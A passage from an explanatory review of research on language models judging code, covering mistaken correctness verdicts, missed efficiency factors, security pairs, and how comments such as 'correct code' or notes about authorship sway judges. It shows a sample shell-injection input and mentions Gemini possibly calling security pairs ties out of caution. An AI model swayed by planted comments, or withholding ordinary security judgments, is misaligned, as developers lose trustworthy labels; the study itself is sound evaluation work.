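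None of the judges ran the programs they objected to. Jin and Chen ran each rejected program alongside the judge's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if the original worked. This reduced GPT-4o's rejections of correct HumanEval programs from 71 to 23 per cent. However, the procedure relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, and a developer who has such tests has little need for a judge.

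### Lenient and harsh judges

Judges were too lenient in one study and too harsh in another, perhaps because the studies used different models, prompts and programs. In the older study, by Gu and colleagues, models had written both the correct and the faulty programs, and the bugs were unintentional. Jin and Chen used the benchmarks' reference solutions as their correct programs, and the bugs in their HumanEval programs had been added on purpose. A deliberate change to a correct program may be easier to spot. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

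A judge can also be both too lenient and too harsh on the same set of programs. On QuixBugs, when Mistral Small only had to answer yes or no, it rejected 40 per cent of the correct programs and accepted 40 per cent of the buggy ones. Changing its strictness would not fix this, because it was bad at telling correct programs from buggy ones.

A judge's strictness matters less when it compares two programs than when it accepts or rejects each one. Suppose a judge assigns each program a level of doubt and rejects any program above a threshold. A prompt that asks for fixes may lower the threshold, so the judge rejects more programs, both correct and incorrect. But when the judge has to choose between two programs, it picks the one with the lower level of doubt, whatever the threshold. It therefore prefers an incorrect program only when it assigns more doubt to the correct one.

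If a developer builds the label from a separate verdict on each program, a harsh judge mainly produces ties. Under the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected every buggy HumanEval program and 73 per cent of the correct ones. It would therefore have chosen the correct program in 27 per cent of the pairs and rejected both programs in the rest. A very lenient judge also ties on most pairs, but because it accepts both programs.

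These ties can lead to faulty preferences when the developer forces the judge to break them. A harsh judge then has to weigh a defect it has invented against a real one. A lenient judge finds both programs acceptable and has to choose between them on grounds that may have nothing to do with correctness. On the palindrome pair, Claude was harsh towards A and lenient towards B, which produces a faulty preference even without a tie.

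Harshness does more damage when a judge filters training examples one by one. A developer who filtered with GPT-4o and the longest prompt would have thrown away almost three quarters of the correct HumanEval programs.

### Does longer reasoning cure this?

Longer reasoning should help with errors like these, since it lets a judge try an input and correct a mistaken initial judgment. But even the best thinking model that Jiang and colleagues tested sometimes chose the worse program, and the newer models that Deng and colleagues tested still accepted some programs with well-hidden faults.

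There is less evidence on whether thinking stops a judge from inventing defects. The newest judge in the overcorrection study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Jin and Chen did not compare the same judge with and without extended thinking. Their results for explanations don't answer the question, because the judges gave their verdicts before their explanations.

Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a judge accurate, because the judge is still tracing the program in writing rather than running it. If it expects the program to work, it may write down the expected result at each step instead of the one the code would produce. Gu and colleagues had their judges reason step by step before deciding whether a program was correct, and let the open models vote over ten attempts, yet those models still scored only about 60 per cent.

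The judge also has to think of an input on which the two programs give different results. A judge that correctly traces both digit-counting programs on −12, 7 or 1,000 will find that they agree, because they differ only on 0. A judge that reasons for longer can try more inputs, but it can still stop before it reaches one that shows the difference.

### The stated reason and the real cause

Liu and colleagues attribute the judges' wrong choices to false claims in the judges' answers. This is the natural reading of Claude's palindrome answer, because the prompt asked for feedback before the verdict, and B would be the better program if it really did find the longest palindrome at the end.

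But a judge can choose the incorrect palindrome program without writing an argument about the direction of the search. Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, based on Mistral 7B, that answers only "A" or "B" with no explanation, and it made the same choice.

The order of the programs may also explain the judges' errors. In all three correctness cases, Claude and DeepSeek chose Program B, which was wrong for the palindrome and digit-counting tasks and right for the lower-case task. A preference for the second program would explain all six choices. However, both judges chose the first program in some of the efficiency and security examples, so they did not always favour the second, and Claude's above-chance score on the correctness pairs shows that it was not ignoring the code. Still, we cannot tell from these three cases alone whether the judges reasoned incorrectly or favoured Program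 B because it came second.

Jin and Chen collected explanations that give more direct evidence that a judge's verdict can contradict its stated reasons. They had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict, not whether the verdict was correct. It found 61 contradictions among its own answers, and in 93 per cent of them GPT-4o had rejected a program while its explanation read like an approval. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually contradicted itself in the opposite way, accepting a program and then describing faults in it.

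Few of GPT-4o's answers contained contradictions, but even the consistent explanations are weak evidence of why it reached its verdicts, because a model that has already answered "no" can easily write an explanation that fits. Explanations can also be wrong when the verdict is right. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation named the right type of bug only 65 per cent of the time.

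To find the cause of a choice, a researcher has to change one thing and repeat the comparison. If the order of the programs caused the choice, swapping them should change which program Claude chooses. If Claude's false claim about the search caused it, Claude should choose A once told which program finds the longer ending. Liu and colleagues report neither test for the palindrome pair.

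## Why do judges prefer slow or vulnerable code?

Judges that prefer a slower program often make true statements about both programs but miss the factor that most affects speed. Judges rarely prefer a vulnerable program when the prompt asks about security and the weakness is visible in a single line. They make more security mistakes when the prompt doesn't mention security, and they struggle when the weakness depends on code they cannot see.

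The clearest cases again come from *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. In the efficiency comparisons, Liu and colleagues looked at tasks on which well-known judges and their own small model disagreed, so the cases exclude any mistake that every model made.

### A thousand steps or a million

In the first efficiency pair, Program B's running time grows in proportion to the input *n*, while Program A's grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. The two functions below, which are not from the pair, count the divisors of a number and show how such a difference can arise.

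```python
from math import isqrt

def linear(n):
    return sum(1 for d in range(1, n + 1) if n % d == 0)

def square_root(n):
    count = 0
    for d in range(1, isqrt(n) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            count += 1 if d * d == n else 2   # d and its partner n / d
    return count
```

Divisors come in pairs, such as 3 and 4 for 12, and the smaller one is never above the square root of *n*. The second function therefore stops at the square root and counts two divisors for each one it finds. When *n* is 1,000,000, the first function takes 1,000,000 steps and the second takes 1,000. Even if each of its steps took three times as long, the second function would still be more than 300 times faster.

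Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B worked out how the running time of each program grows. Mistral Large 2 made only general remarks and chose the slower program for being "straightforward". The program may well be straightforward, but that has no bearing on its speed. Mistral Large 2 had the highest efficiency score of all the judges in this benchmark, so it could probably have analysed the running time here but didn't. The prompt asked for brief feedback and did not tell the judge to analyse running time.

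Growth rates determine which function is faster only for large inputs. When *n* is 4, the functions above take four steps and two steps, and computing the square root may take more time than it saves.

### A built-in function against a loop

The two programs in the second pair have the same growth rate. One calls `str.count`, Python's built-in method for counting how often a piece of text occurs in a string. The other counts with a hand-written loop that goes through the string once. DeepSeek V2.5 chose the loop, which is slower.

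When a loop counts matches in a string one character at a time, the standard Python interpreter runs several small instructions for each character, and each instruction adds overhead. `str.count` does the whole job in compiled C code, using search algorithms that specialists have tuned. A judge that compares only growth rates would find no difference between the two programs.

*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) similarly reports that some programs using hash tables, a structure for looking up stored items, exceeded their time limits on demanding inputs. The project set these limits by timing a reference version of each classic algorithm. Extra memory accesses can slow a program down without changing how its running time grows with input size.

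Liu and colleagues suggest that judges underrate built-in functions because the code inside them isn't shown in the prompt, whereas all the optimisations in a hand-written loop are. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. A direct test would be to tell DeepSeek that `str.count` runs as compiled code and see whether its choice changes.

A judge that always favoured built-in functions would still sometimes prefer slow code. The expression `{c: s.count(c) for c in s}` counts every character in a string *s*, but it calls `str.count` again for each position. On a string of 10,000 characters, it reads 100 million characters, while a hand-written loop needs to read only 10,000.

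Knowledge of this kind probably matters even more in data science, where programs rely heavily on large libraries. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) sorts 868 pairs of slow and fast data science programs into five categories by the optimisation in the fast one. Four of the categories require knowledge of particular libraries, and the fifth consists of general algorithmic improvements, such as stopping early or looking items up in an index. The benchmark tests models that write code, so it doesn't measure how often a judge would miss these optimisations.

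### Stopping early

The third pair involves finding repeated items in a list. Program B compares each item with the rest of the list and returns as soon as it finds a repeat. It gets the rest of the list with `lst[i+1:]`, which makes a copy. DeepSeek V2.5 objected to the copies and chose the other program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed the early return and chose B but overlooked the copies. B was faster on the test input.

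DeepSeek was right that B makes unnecessary copies, but whether they matter depends on the list. For a list of 10,000 items, we can compare B with a hypothetical program that puts every item into a set (a collection without repeats) and then checks whether the set is smaller than the list.

| The list | Work done by Program B | Work done by the set program |
|---|---|---|
| The first two items are equal | Copies 9,999 items and stops after one comparison | Adds 10,000 items to a set |
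| All items are different | Copies about 50 million items and makes as many comparisons | Adds 10,000 items to a set |

Python copies lists very quickly, so B wins easily on the first list. It loses by a wide margin on the second.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the early return makes up for the copying when the list has a repeat near the start. Their prompt did not include the input used for the measurement, so a judge that expected lists without repeats could have had a good reason to reject B. Claude's choice matched the oracle, but Claude had overlooked the copying, which could have reversed the result on another list.

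### Which input, and which machine?

The choice of test inputs rarely reverses a result, at least for programming-contest problems. *PerfArena* (2026) compares the running times of programs by 13 language models. For ten problems, it also compared the results from a reduced set of test inputs with those from the full set. The winner or tie stayed the same in 86.4 per cent of the comparisons between Python programs and 84.1 per cent of those between C++ programs. At most 1.7 per cent of the results reversed, and most of the other changes were between a win and a tie.

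This check is only partly reassuring, because the reduced set was part of the full set and the project weighted its inputs, presumably to represent the full set. It does not show what would happen with a very different kind of input, such as a list without repeats instead of one with an early repeat.

Near-ties are more common than reversals. For one of the Python problems in the *PerfArena* check, 46 of the 78 pairs of programs tied on the full set of inputs. *DSEffi-Bench* counts a program as faster only if it is at least 10 per cent faster. On tasks that both models solved, GPT-5.4's program was faster than the other model's in 45.9 per cent of comparisons on average and slower in 23.7 per cent. In the remaining 30 per cent or so, neither program was faster by that margin.

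CodePrefBench leaves such pairs out, but a developer who has a judge label ordinary model output will see many of them. Even timing the programs may not settle these comparisons. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) lists interference from other work on the machine, the operating system's scheduling, and the contents of the processor's fast memory as sources of timing noise.

Which program is faster can also depend on the machine. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tests GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, written by language models. It compares them with the standard operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. On Nvidia's A100 processor, 18 per cent of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76 per cent on Nvidia's L20. A kernel's speed relative to PyTorch typically differed by a factor of about two between its best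 and worst machines, and in the most extreme case by a factor of 21. Many such comparisons therefore have no correct answer unless the machine is specified.

### Newer evidence on running time

*GPU Forecasters* (2026) gives the model a reference kernel, a new kernel and a description of the hardware, and has it predict how the two kernels' speeds compare. This is meant to save time, because compiling a single kernel can take tens of seconds and an automated search may produce thousands of them.

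The paper considers rough judgments more realistic than exact ones. A model might classify a kernel as much slower, about the same, moderately faster or much faster. The paper proposes relying on the model where its forecasts are reliable and measuring the kernel where the model is uncertain. Developers who collect efficiency labels could do the same, provided the judge is usually uncertain when it is wrong. In the cases above, DeepSeek and Mistral Large 2 chose the slower program instead of calling a tie, so developers can't rely on an answer just because it looks confident.

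The form of the question also affects which code a model selects. In *Bridging Functional Correctness and Runtime Efficiency Gaps in LLM-Based Code Translation* (2026), a model selects the best of several translations of a program into another programming language. The selected translations were more often correct and ran faster when the model compared them two at a time than when it saw the whole list at once. This supports asking for pairwise comparisons, but it does not show how often the model picked the faster program of a pair.

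Reward models have an even poorer record on efficiency, and Paul and colleagues consider most of them unusable for scoring it. Little published evidence shows how well current general-purpose models choose the faster of two ordinary programs. The best judges in CodePrefBench were wrong on almost one efficiency pair in five, but they date from 2024. Thinking models improved greatly on correctness and may have improved on efficiency too, since extra reasoning should help with working out growth rates. It is less clear that reasoning would make up for missing knowledge of how a library function works.

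### A dangerous function that was not there

In the first security pair, only Program A used `exec`, a Python function that runs text as code. If attackers can influence the text, they can make the program do anything it has permission to do. Mistral Large 2 identified this danger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose Program A, wrongly stating that both programs used `exec`.

This mistake differs from those in the efficiency pairs because Claude's claim about B was false. A judge that believes both programs have the same serious weakness has to decide on something less important. That may have happened here, although the small model that Liu and colleagues trained, which gives no reasons, also chose A.

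Such errors were rare. Claude scored 98.1 per cent on the 207 security pairs and called none a tie, so it chose the vulnerable program four times. Liu and colleagues note that it solved many similar pairs involving `exec` or the related function `eval`.

### Shell injection

The programs in the second security pair run `ps`, a command that lists the processes on a computer. Program A starts it with `os.popen` and Program B with `subprocess.run`. The difference is whether a shell, the program that interprets typed commands, gets to read the text. The following lines illustrate it, with `pid` standing for a process number that comes from a user:

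```python
os.popen("ps -p " + pid)                     # a shell reads the whole line
subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid])            # no shell is involved
subprocess.run("ps -p " + pid, shell=True)   # a shell reads the whole line
```

If an attacker enters `1; rm notes.txt` as the process number, the first line would run `ps` and then delete the file, because a shell treats the semicolon as a break between commands. This is called shell injection. The second line passes the attacker's text directly to `ps`, which rejects it as an invalid process number.

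Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small model both chose B. Gemini 1.5 Pro called the pair a tie because it judged that an attacker could inject commands into both programs. All three developers chose A, the vulnerable program. That was unusual, because a majority of them chose the vulnerable program in only about seven of the 207 pairs.

`subprocess.run` avoids shell injection only when it doesn't run a shell. The third line above calls the same function but is as dangerous as the first, because `shell=True` passes the text to a shell. Running a shell as the program, with the attacker's text as its command, would have the same effect. A judge that had only learned to prefer `subprocess.run` would get the pair in the benchmark right but could still approve the third line.

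Input can still be unsafe when code avoids the shell. Some programs treat text that begins with a hyphen as an option, so an attacker may be able to change what the program does without injecting a second command. A careful programmer would also check that `pid` is a number.

### A remote danger and an obvious one

Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the third security pair, SHA-1 versus SHA-256 with the neutral instruction, a tie because of timing attacks. Liu and colleagues accept that timing attacks are possible in theory but consider them much less practical than exploiting the known weakness of SHA-1. The concern about timing attacks also applied to both programs, so it was no reason to prefer either one.

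Gemini's answer, like DeepSeek's objection to the copied lists, rested on a lesser concern instead of the decisive one. The effect on a training set differs, though, because DeepSeek produced a wrong label and Gemini only a tie. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemini's many ties on security may reflect deliberate caution, since someone asking which program is vulnerable could be planning an attack.

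Of the three security cases, only the one with `exec` involves a well-known judge preferring the vulnerable program. The three cases show that judges can make this mistake, but they are too few to show which kinds of vulnerability judges tend to miss.

### When the prompt does not mention security

A judge that can recognise a vulnerability may still overlook it if the prompt asks only for the better program. Liu and colleagues tested this on two of their own preference models, which answer "A" or "B" without an explanation. They compared a criterion that named the property being judged with a general criterion and with no criterion. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

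| Model | Criterion in the prompt | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Mistral Nemo (12B) | specific | 63.0 | 68.8 | 95.2 |
| | general | 61.4 | 70.2 | 92.3 |
| | none | 64.8 | 64.5 | 82.6 |
| Based on Mistral 7B | specific | 59.5 | 69.3 | 91.8 |
| | general | 58.2 | 65.3 | 91.8 |
| | none | 55.0 | 60.8 | 73.9 |

Removing the criterion had the largest effect on security. Mistral Nemo's error rate on the 207 pairs rose from 4.8 to 17.4 per cent, and Mistral 7B's rose from 8.2 to 26.1 per cent. These models cannot declare a tie, so each error means that the model chose the vulnerable program.

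The programs were the same, so the models could still recognise the weaknesses. A general criterion was enough for them to keep most or all of their accuracy on security. The effect on correctness was mixed. Mistral Nemo did slightly better without a criterion, but the difference could easily be chance.

Part of the drop may have occurred because Liu and colleagues had trained both models on examples that included a criterion, so a prompt without one was unlike their training data. Paul and colleagues avoided this problem by training one version of their 8-billion-parameter reward model without any criteria in its prompts and comparing it with the normal version, whose prompts usually named one. The version without criteria scored 80.8 per cent on efficiency and 91.9 per cent on security, compared with 83.7 and 93.3 per cent for the normal version. These differences are much smaller than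 those in the table.

Neither experiment tested a general-purpose judge such as Claude, and both used pairs built around a known difference. In each security pair, one program has a weakness that the other lacks, and there may be few other differences. A model asked only which program is better can therefore still notice the weakness and base its choice on it.

The two programs in an ordinary pair differ in many ways. The vulnerable one may also be shorter, clearer or closer to the instruction, and a judge may choose it for those reasons without considering security. Such a label is not strictly a faulty preference, because the prompt gave no criterion for it to contradict, but it still trains the code generator to produce vulnerable code. How often this happens in real training data is unknown.

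A specific criterion can also lead a judge to prefer vulnerable code if it is the wrong one for the purpose. Checking an input before using it takes time, so a program that skips the check may be slightly faster. A judge asked to compare efficiency would correctly label that program as the better one, but a generator trained on many such labels could learn to leave out checks that protect the program.

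### Weaknesses outside the snippet

The security pairs in CodePrefBench are much easier than many real ones. Their vulnerabilities match patterns that a static analyser looks for, and both programs in each pair are short and self-contained. Liu and colleagues name this as a limitation and want future work to include code from the rest of a project.

*PatchCon* (2026), which presents a method for training vulnerability detectors, points out that a vulnerable function and its repaired version usually share most of their code. A model that relies on a function's general appearance will give both versions nearly the same score. The usual tests can hide this failure because they count correct verdicts on individual functions. They do not check whether the model rates the vulnerable version as more dangerous than its repair, which is the comparison a preference label depends on.

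Some functions do not contain enough information for anyone to tell whether they are vulnerable. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) examines real repairs that changed only one function but make sense only when read with other code. One repair looks like an ordinary defensive check, but the danger comes from parts of the program that run at the same time.

Suppose a function writes to a network connection, and the repair adds a check that the connection is still open. If nothing else can close the connection, the check is unnecessary. If another part of the program can close it and free its memory, the original function may write to memory that now belongs to something else. The judge sees the same two versions of the function in both cases, but the check fixes a vulnerability only in the second. A judge might still choose the repaired version because checks generally look safe, and it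 would be right without having understood the vulnerability.

*Mono* (2025) tested 13 language models on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions from real software. The models saw the functions one at a time and judged whether each was vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, did best, judging both functions correctly in 47 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Supplying relevant code from outside the function helped every model, but only by 1.5 to 7.2 per cent.

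Many of the remaining 53 per cent are probably ties rather than faulty preferences, with DeepSeek-R1 calling both versions vulnerable or both safe. Even so, 47 per cent is far below the scores of 95 per cent or more that many judges achieved on the security pairs in CodePrefBench. Missing context does not seem to be the only reason, because the models still failed on many pairs when given context. Perhaps it was the wrong context, or the models could not use it.

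Two other papers suggest that near-perfect scores are unrepresentative. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) used a language model to judge the security of generated functions, after giving it descriptions of how the vulnerabilities arise and how to fix them. People who inspected its verdicts found that 77 to 81 per cent were right, depending on the programming language. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) report in *SecCodePRM* that general-purpose models such as GPT-oss-120B write code well but are often unreliable at detecting vulnerabilities, and that detectors based on language models can become less effective as the code gets longer.

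In all these tests, the model judged one piece of code at a time. Comparing two versions directly could be easier, because the judge can see exactly which lines differ and assess their purpose. It could also be misleading, because the version with more checks will often look safer whether or not the checks matter. Very little evidence shows how current judges choose between two realistic programs when the weakness depends on code elsewhere in the project.

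Building such a test would require a better oracle than the one in CodePrefBench. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) compared human experts' security assessments of generated programs with those of language models and static analysers. The analysers generally missed vulnerabilities that the experts found. The paper's own judge model, VC-Judge, agreed most closely with the experts, although it also missed some vulnerabilities. When a judge and a static analyser disagree about a realistic program, the analyser may therefore be wrong.

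## Which superficial features change a judge's verdict?

Comments that make a claim about a program have some of the largest documented effects on a judge's verdict. Variable names, unused functions, the order of the programs and notes about their origin also affect it, though the direction of the effect sometimes depends on the judge. None of these surface cues changes what the program does. Researchers have focused most on order, length, authority (a claim that an expert or respected source stands behind the program) and self-preference (a judge's tendency to choose its own work).

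### One program, seven versions

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 200 beginner-level contest problems for each of five languages: C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Each problem came with one correct and one wrong program, both written by people. Moon and colleagues removed all the comments and then made six altered versions of each program, with one change in each:

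- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment saying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment saying that a beginner wrote it
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never calls

Six judges, all from 2024 or early 2025, read one program at a time, reasoned in writing and then answered "correct" or "incorrect". The table shows the Python results for four of them. Each cell gives the percentage of correct programs the judge accepted, then the percentage of incorrect programs it accepted.

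| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 83.3 / 41.9 |
| Expert author | 84.6 / 39.2 | 81.3 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 18.7 | 46.2 / 16.5 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 / 29.0 | 76.0 / 32.2 | 53.2 / 13.2 | 49.5 / 15.1 |
| Misleading description | 60.5 / 17.5 | 68.8 / 23.5 | 48.7 / 14.5 | 24.5 / 7.0 |
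| Random variable names | 87.3 / 44.6 | 84.3 / 48.2 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 50.0 / 18.1 |
| Unused function | 77.7 / 32.8 | 81.6 / 43.2 | 60.7 / 19.8 | 44.4 / 17.2 |

GPT-4o accepted about 74 of the 200 wrong Python programs (36.9 per cent) when they had no comment, and 98 (49.0 per cent) when they had the comment "correct code" at the top. With the comment, it also accepted about 15 more of the correct programs. The comment carried no information about whether a program was correct, since it appeared on right and wrong programs alike.

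This comment affected every judge in the same way in every language. The effect was largest for the two Llama models. With the comment, the smaller one (8 billion parameters) accepted 54.8 per cent of correct Java programs, up from 19.7 per cent, and 41.0 per cent of wrong ones, up from 9.9 per cent.

Overall accuracy can hide the effect. Averaged over correct and wrong Python programs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.9 to 71.6 per cent, but Claude's rose from 72.5 to 74.1 and Llama 70B's from 66.3 to 70.7. Those two judges had been rejecting too many correct programs, and a comment that merely claimed correctness happened to offset this. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that the comment was harmless or even useful.

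### Misleading descriptions

The misleading comments had the opposite effect. The language model o4-mini wrote them after being told to describe the code wrongly while using one or two terms from the task. GPT-4o accepted 86.5 per cent of correct Java programs without the comments but only 59.8 per cent with them. It also caught more of the incorrect Java programs, 78.5 per cent instead of 63.3 per cent, because it rejected more programs overall.

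In a case that Moon and colleagues reproduce, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and rejected a correct program because of it. With the "correct code" comment, the judge could reason soundly about a wrong program and still approve it. Jin and Chen also collected explanations in which the reasoning was sound but the verdict did not match it.

A false comment doesn't affect whether the code implements the task, which is what the judge was asked to decide. It is still a defect, and a reviewer would be right to complain about it.

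The misleading comments changed the larger judges' accuracy more than the smaller judges'. The average change was 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and 19.1 points for the larger Llama model and 11.7 for the smaller. This comparison is a little unfair to the larger models. The smaller Llama model accepted only 12 per cent of the correct Python programs before the comments were added, so its acceptance rate had little room to fall.

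### Cues that work differently on different judges

Adding an unused function made GPT-4o accept fewer Python programs and Gemini accept more. The comment about an expert author slightly raised acceptance by GPT-4o and Gemini in most cases, but had no consistent effect on Claude or Llama 70B. The comment about a beginner lowered Claude's acceptance of correct JavaScript programs by 18.8 points and Llama 70B's by half a point. With only 200 programs of each kind per language, differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

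Random variable names usually made judges more lenient, even though they make a program harder to read. In a further experiment with Gemini and Python, names of a single random letter made the judge slightly harsher. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length up to 48 letters. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. A simpler explanation is that the judge fails to follow the program, misses the fault and accepts by default. In the paper's only example of renaming changing a verdict, the judge did reason incorrectly about the code.

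More unused functions also made Gemini more lenient. With eight of them, it accepted 89.3 per cent of the correct Python programs and 53.4 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 79.7 and 36.5 per cent originally. The functions made the programs more than five times as long, and the experiment cannot separate the possible effects of length, apparent complexity and the difficulty of finding a fault in a longer program.

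In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested less artificial changes. They took 332 correct programs that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, and rewrote each one without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or swapping two independent statements. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21 per cent of the rewritten Java programs and 36 per cent of the rewritten Python ones.

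The rewriting probably didn't cause all of those rejections. Crupi and colleagues selected programs that both models had accepted once, and a judge whose answers vary between runs would reject some of them the second time even if they were unchanged. Both models still distinguished harmless changes from harmful ones, since they rejected at least 88 per cent of the versions with a deliberately inserted bug.

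### Writing test cases first

A judge that checks a program against specific inputs should have less reason to rely on comments. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini on the Python programs. Gemini wrote at least three test cases, each with an input and an expected output, then worked through the program on them in writing, without running it.

This helped somewhat. "Correct code" now raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, and the misleading comments lowered its acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. The average shift across all six changes fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points on wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones.

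However, this method lowered accuracy on programs without any cue. Gemini's acceptance of correct, unaltered programs fell from 79.7 to 63.8 per cent, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent. One likely reason is that the judge sometimes wrote down a wrong expected output or traced the program incorrectly, and then rejected the program. The method could make the labels worse for a developer whose programs contain few misleading comments.

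### When a cue reverses a choice between two programs

The verdicts so far concern one program at a time, and a shift in them need not change which of two programs a judge chooses. Suppose again that a judge chooses the program it doubts less. If its doubt is 3 for a correct program and 5 for a wrong one, it chooses correctly. If the comment "correct code" lowers doubt by 3 and appears in both programs, the doubts fall to 0 and 2 and the choice stays the same. If the comment appears only in the wrong program, the doubts are 3 and 2, and the judge chooses the wrong program.

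A cue that appears only in the wrong program therefore reverses the judge's choice when its effect is larger than the gap in doubt between the two programs. Pairs that the judge finds easy have a wide gap, so the cue changes the verdict only on close pairs. A cue that appears only in the correct program never causes a faulty preference in this model, although it can produce a correct label for a bad reason.

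A superficial feature that both programs share cancels out only if it affects them equally, and random variable names seem not to. With such names, Gemini accepted 4.6 percentage points more of the correct Python programs but 11.7 points more of the wrong ones, so the difference between its two acceptance rates shrank. If the names make faults harder to find, they mainly help the faulty program, even when both programs have equally bad names.

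The same reasoning applies if a developer builds each label from two separate verdicts. The table below shows the resulting percentages of pairs, calculated from GPT-4o's Python acceptance rates and again assuming the two verdicts are independent.

| Which program says "correct code" | Correct program preferred | Tie | Wrong program preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53.4 | 40.9 | 5.6 |
| Both | 47.0 | 49.2 | 3.8 |
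| Only the correct one | 58.2 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| Only the wrong one | 43.2 | 49.3 | 7.5 |

If the developer discards the ties, 9.6 per cent of the labels are faulty when neither program has the comment, and 14.8 per cent are faulty when only the wrong program has it. When both have it, fewer labels are faulty than when neither does, but more pairs end in ties.

None of these experiments measured how often the two programs in a real training pair carry different cues. Two samples from one model for the same prompt will tend to have similar naming and commenting, so many cues should cancel out. Cues are more likely to differ in pairs that combine a human solution with a model's attempt, or the work of two different models.

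### Notes about the two answers

*Bias in the Loop* tested pairwise choices on the pairs from all three CodeJudgeBench tasks, without changing the answers. Eleven of its twelve cues were short notes in the judge's prompt that described the first answer, A, and usually contrasted it with the second, B. One note called A "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and B the original draft. The twelfth cue was the order of the answers. The judges were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, and an unspecified GPT model.

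The Qwen judges saw each pair in both orders, so the right answer was A in one order and B in the other. The next table gives accuracy on code generation in per cent. The "chose A" column is calculated from the two accuracies before it.

| Note about answer A | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, A right | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, B right | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose A | GPT, A right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 44.3 | 58.4 | 80.0 |
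| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6 | 8.4 | 92.1 | 88.9 |
| Refined revision | 86.9 | 16.8 | 85.1 | 89.2 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1 | 23.9 | 77.1 | 84.2 |
| From a well-known model | 66.1 | 38.7 | 63.7 | 82.5 |
| From the judge's own model family | 63.5 | 46.2 | 58.7 | 79.9 |
| Preferred by 90% of developers | 58.3 | 47.2 | 55.5 | 73.8 |
| Extended, highly detailed | 30.4 | 72.1 | 29.1 | 70.0 |

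A note about A's tone made Qwen2.5-Coder-3B choose A 92 per cent of the time, whether A was right or wrong. Its average accuracy over both orders fell only from 52.6 to 50.5 per cent, because it was already close to guessing. Its strong preference for A shows how a weak judge behaves when it has almost no other basis for a choice.

Qwen3-4B was more accurate and less easily swayed. On code repair, the "refined revision" note shows how much the difficulty of the pair matters. It raised this judge's accuracy on easy pairs by 3 points when A was right and lowered it by 2 when B was right. On hard pairs, the changes were 19 and 18 points. Easy pairs should have a wide gap in doubt and hard pairs a narrow one, so this is what the simple model above predicts. (Qwen3-4B gave an answer in the required form only about 44 per cent of the time, so the pairs behind these figures may differ from one condition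 to another.)

The GPT results are harder to interpret because the project tested the notes on GPT only with the right answer in first place, as A. The "refined revision" note raised GPT's accuracy on code generation from 80.0 to 89.2 per cent, but a judge that chose A more often would show the same improvement. With the Qwen judges, this note raised accuracy when the right answer was A and lowered it when the right answer was B. On unit tests, some notes that sound like praise lowered GPT's accuracy, which fell from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent when the note named a well-known model as A's source and to 61.0 when it mentioned A's "rich formatting and engaging trivia".

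A note of this kind appears in the judge's instructions, so it deserves more trust than a comment in the code, which comes from whoever wrote the program. A human reviewer who heard from the organiser that one answer was a corrected version of the other would also favour the corrected one, and would usually be right.

Even without notes, the two Qwen judges leaned different ways, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B towards the first answer and Qwen3-4B towards the second. The order effect therefore has no fixed direction in these judges, as Jiang and colleagues found in larger ones.

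### Longer explanations and developers' taste

Judges were less likely to choose A when a note described it as "extended, highly detailed" and B as "concise, to-the-point", which is a compliment. The note changed only the description of A, not its length, so the result shows how judges react to being told about length. It need not contradict the common finding that judges favour longer answers.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* provides evidence from real answers of different lengths. It compared 13 judges with choices that developers made while using AI tools, in about 500 cases for each of three kinds of work:

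- In code completion, the developer picked one of two suggestions to insert into a file.
- In code editing, the developer marked some code, described a change and picked one of two results.
- In chat, the developer asked a programming question and picked one of two replies.

The project showed each pair in both orders and, for its main measure, dropped pairs where the judge's choice changed. The best judge agreed with the developer on 68.1 per cent of the remaining pairs for completions, 56.1 per cent for edits and 67.4 per cent for chat, which is 6 to 18 points above chance. A different judge was best for each task.

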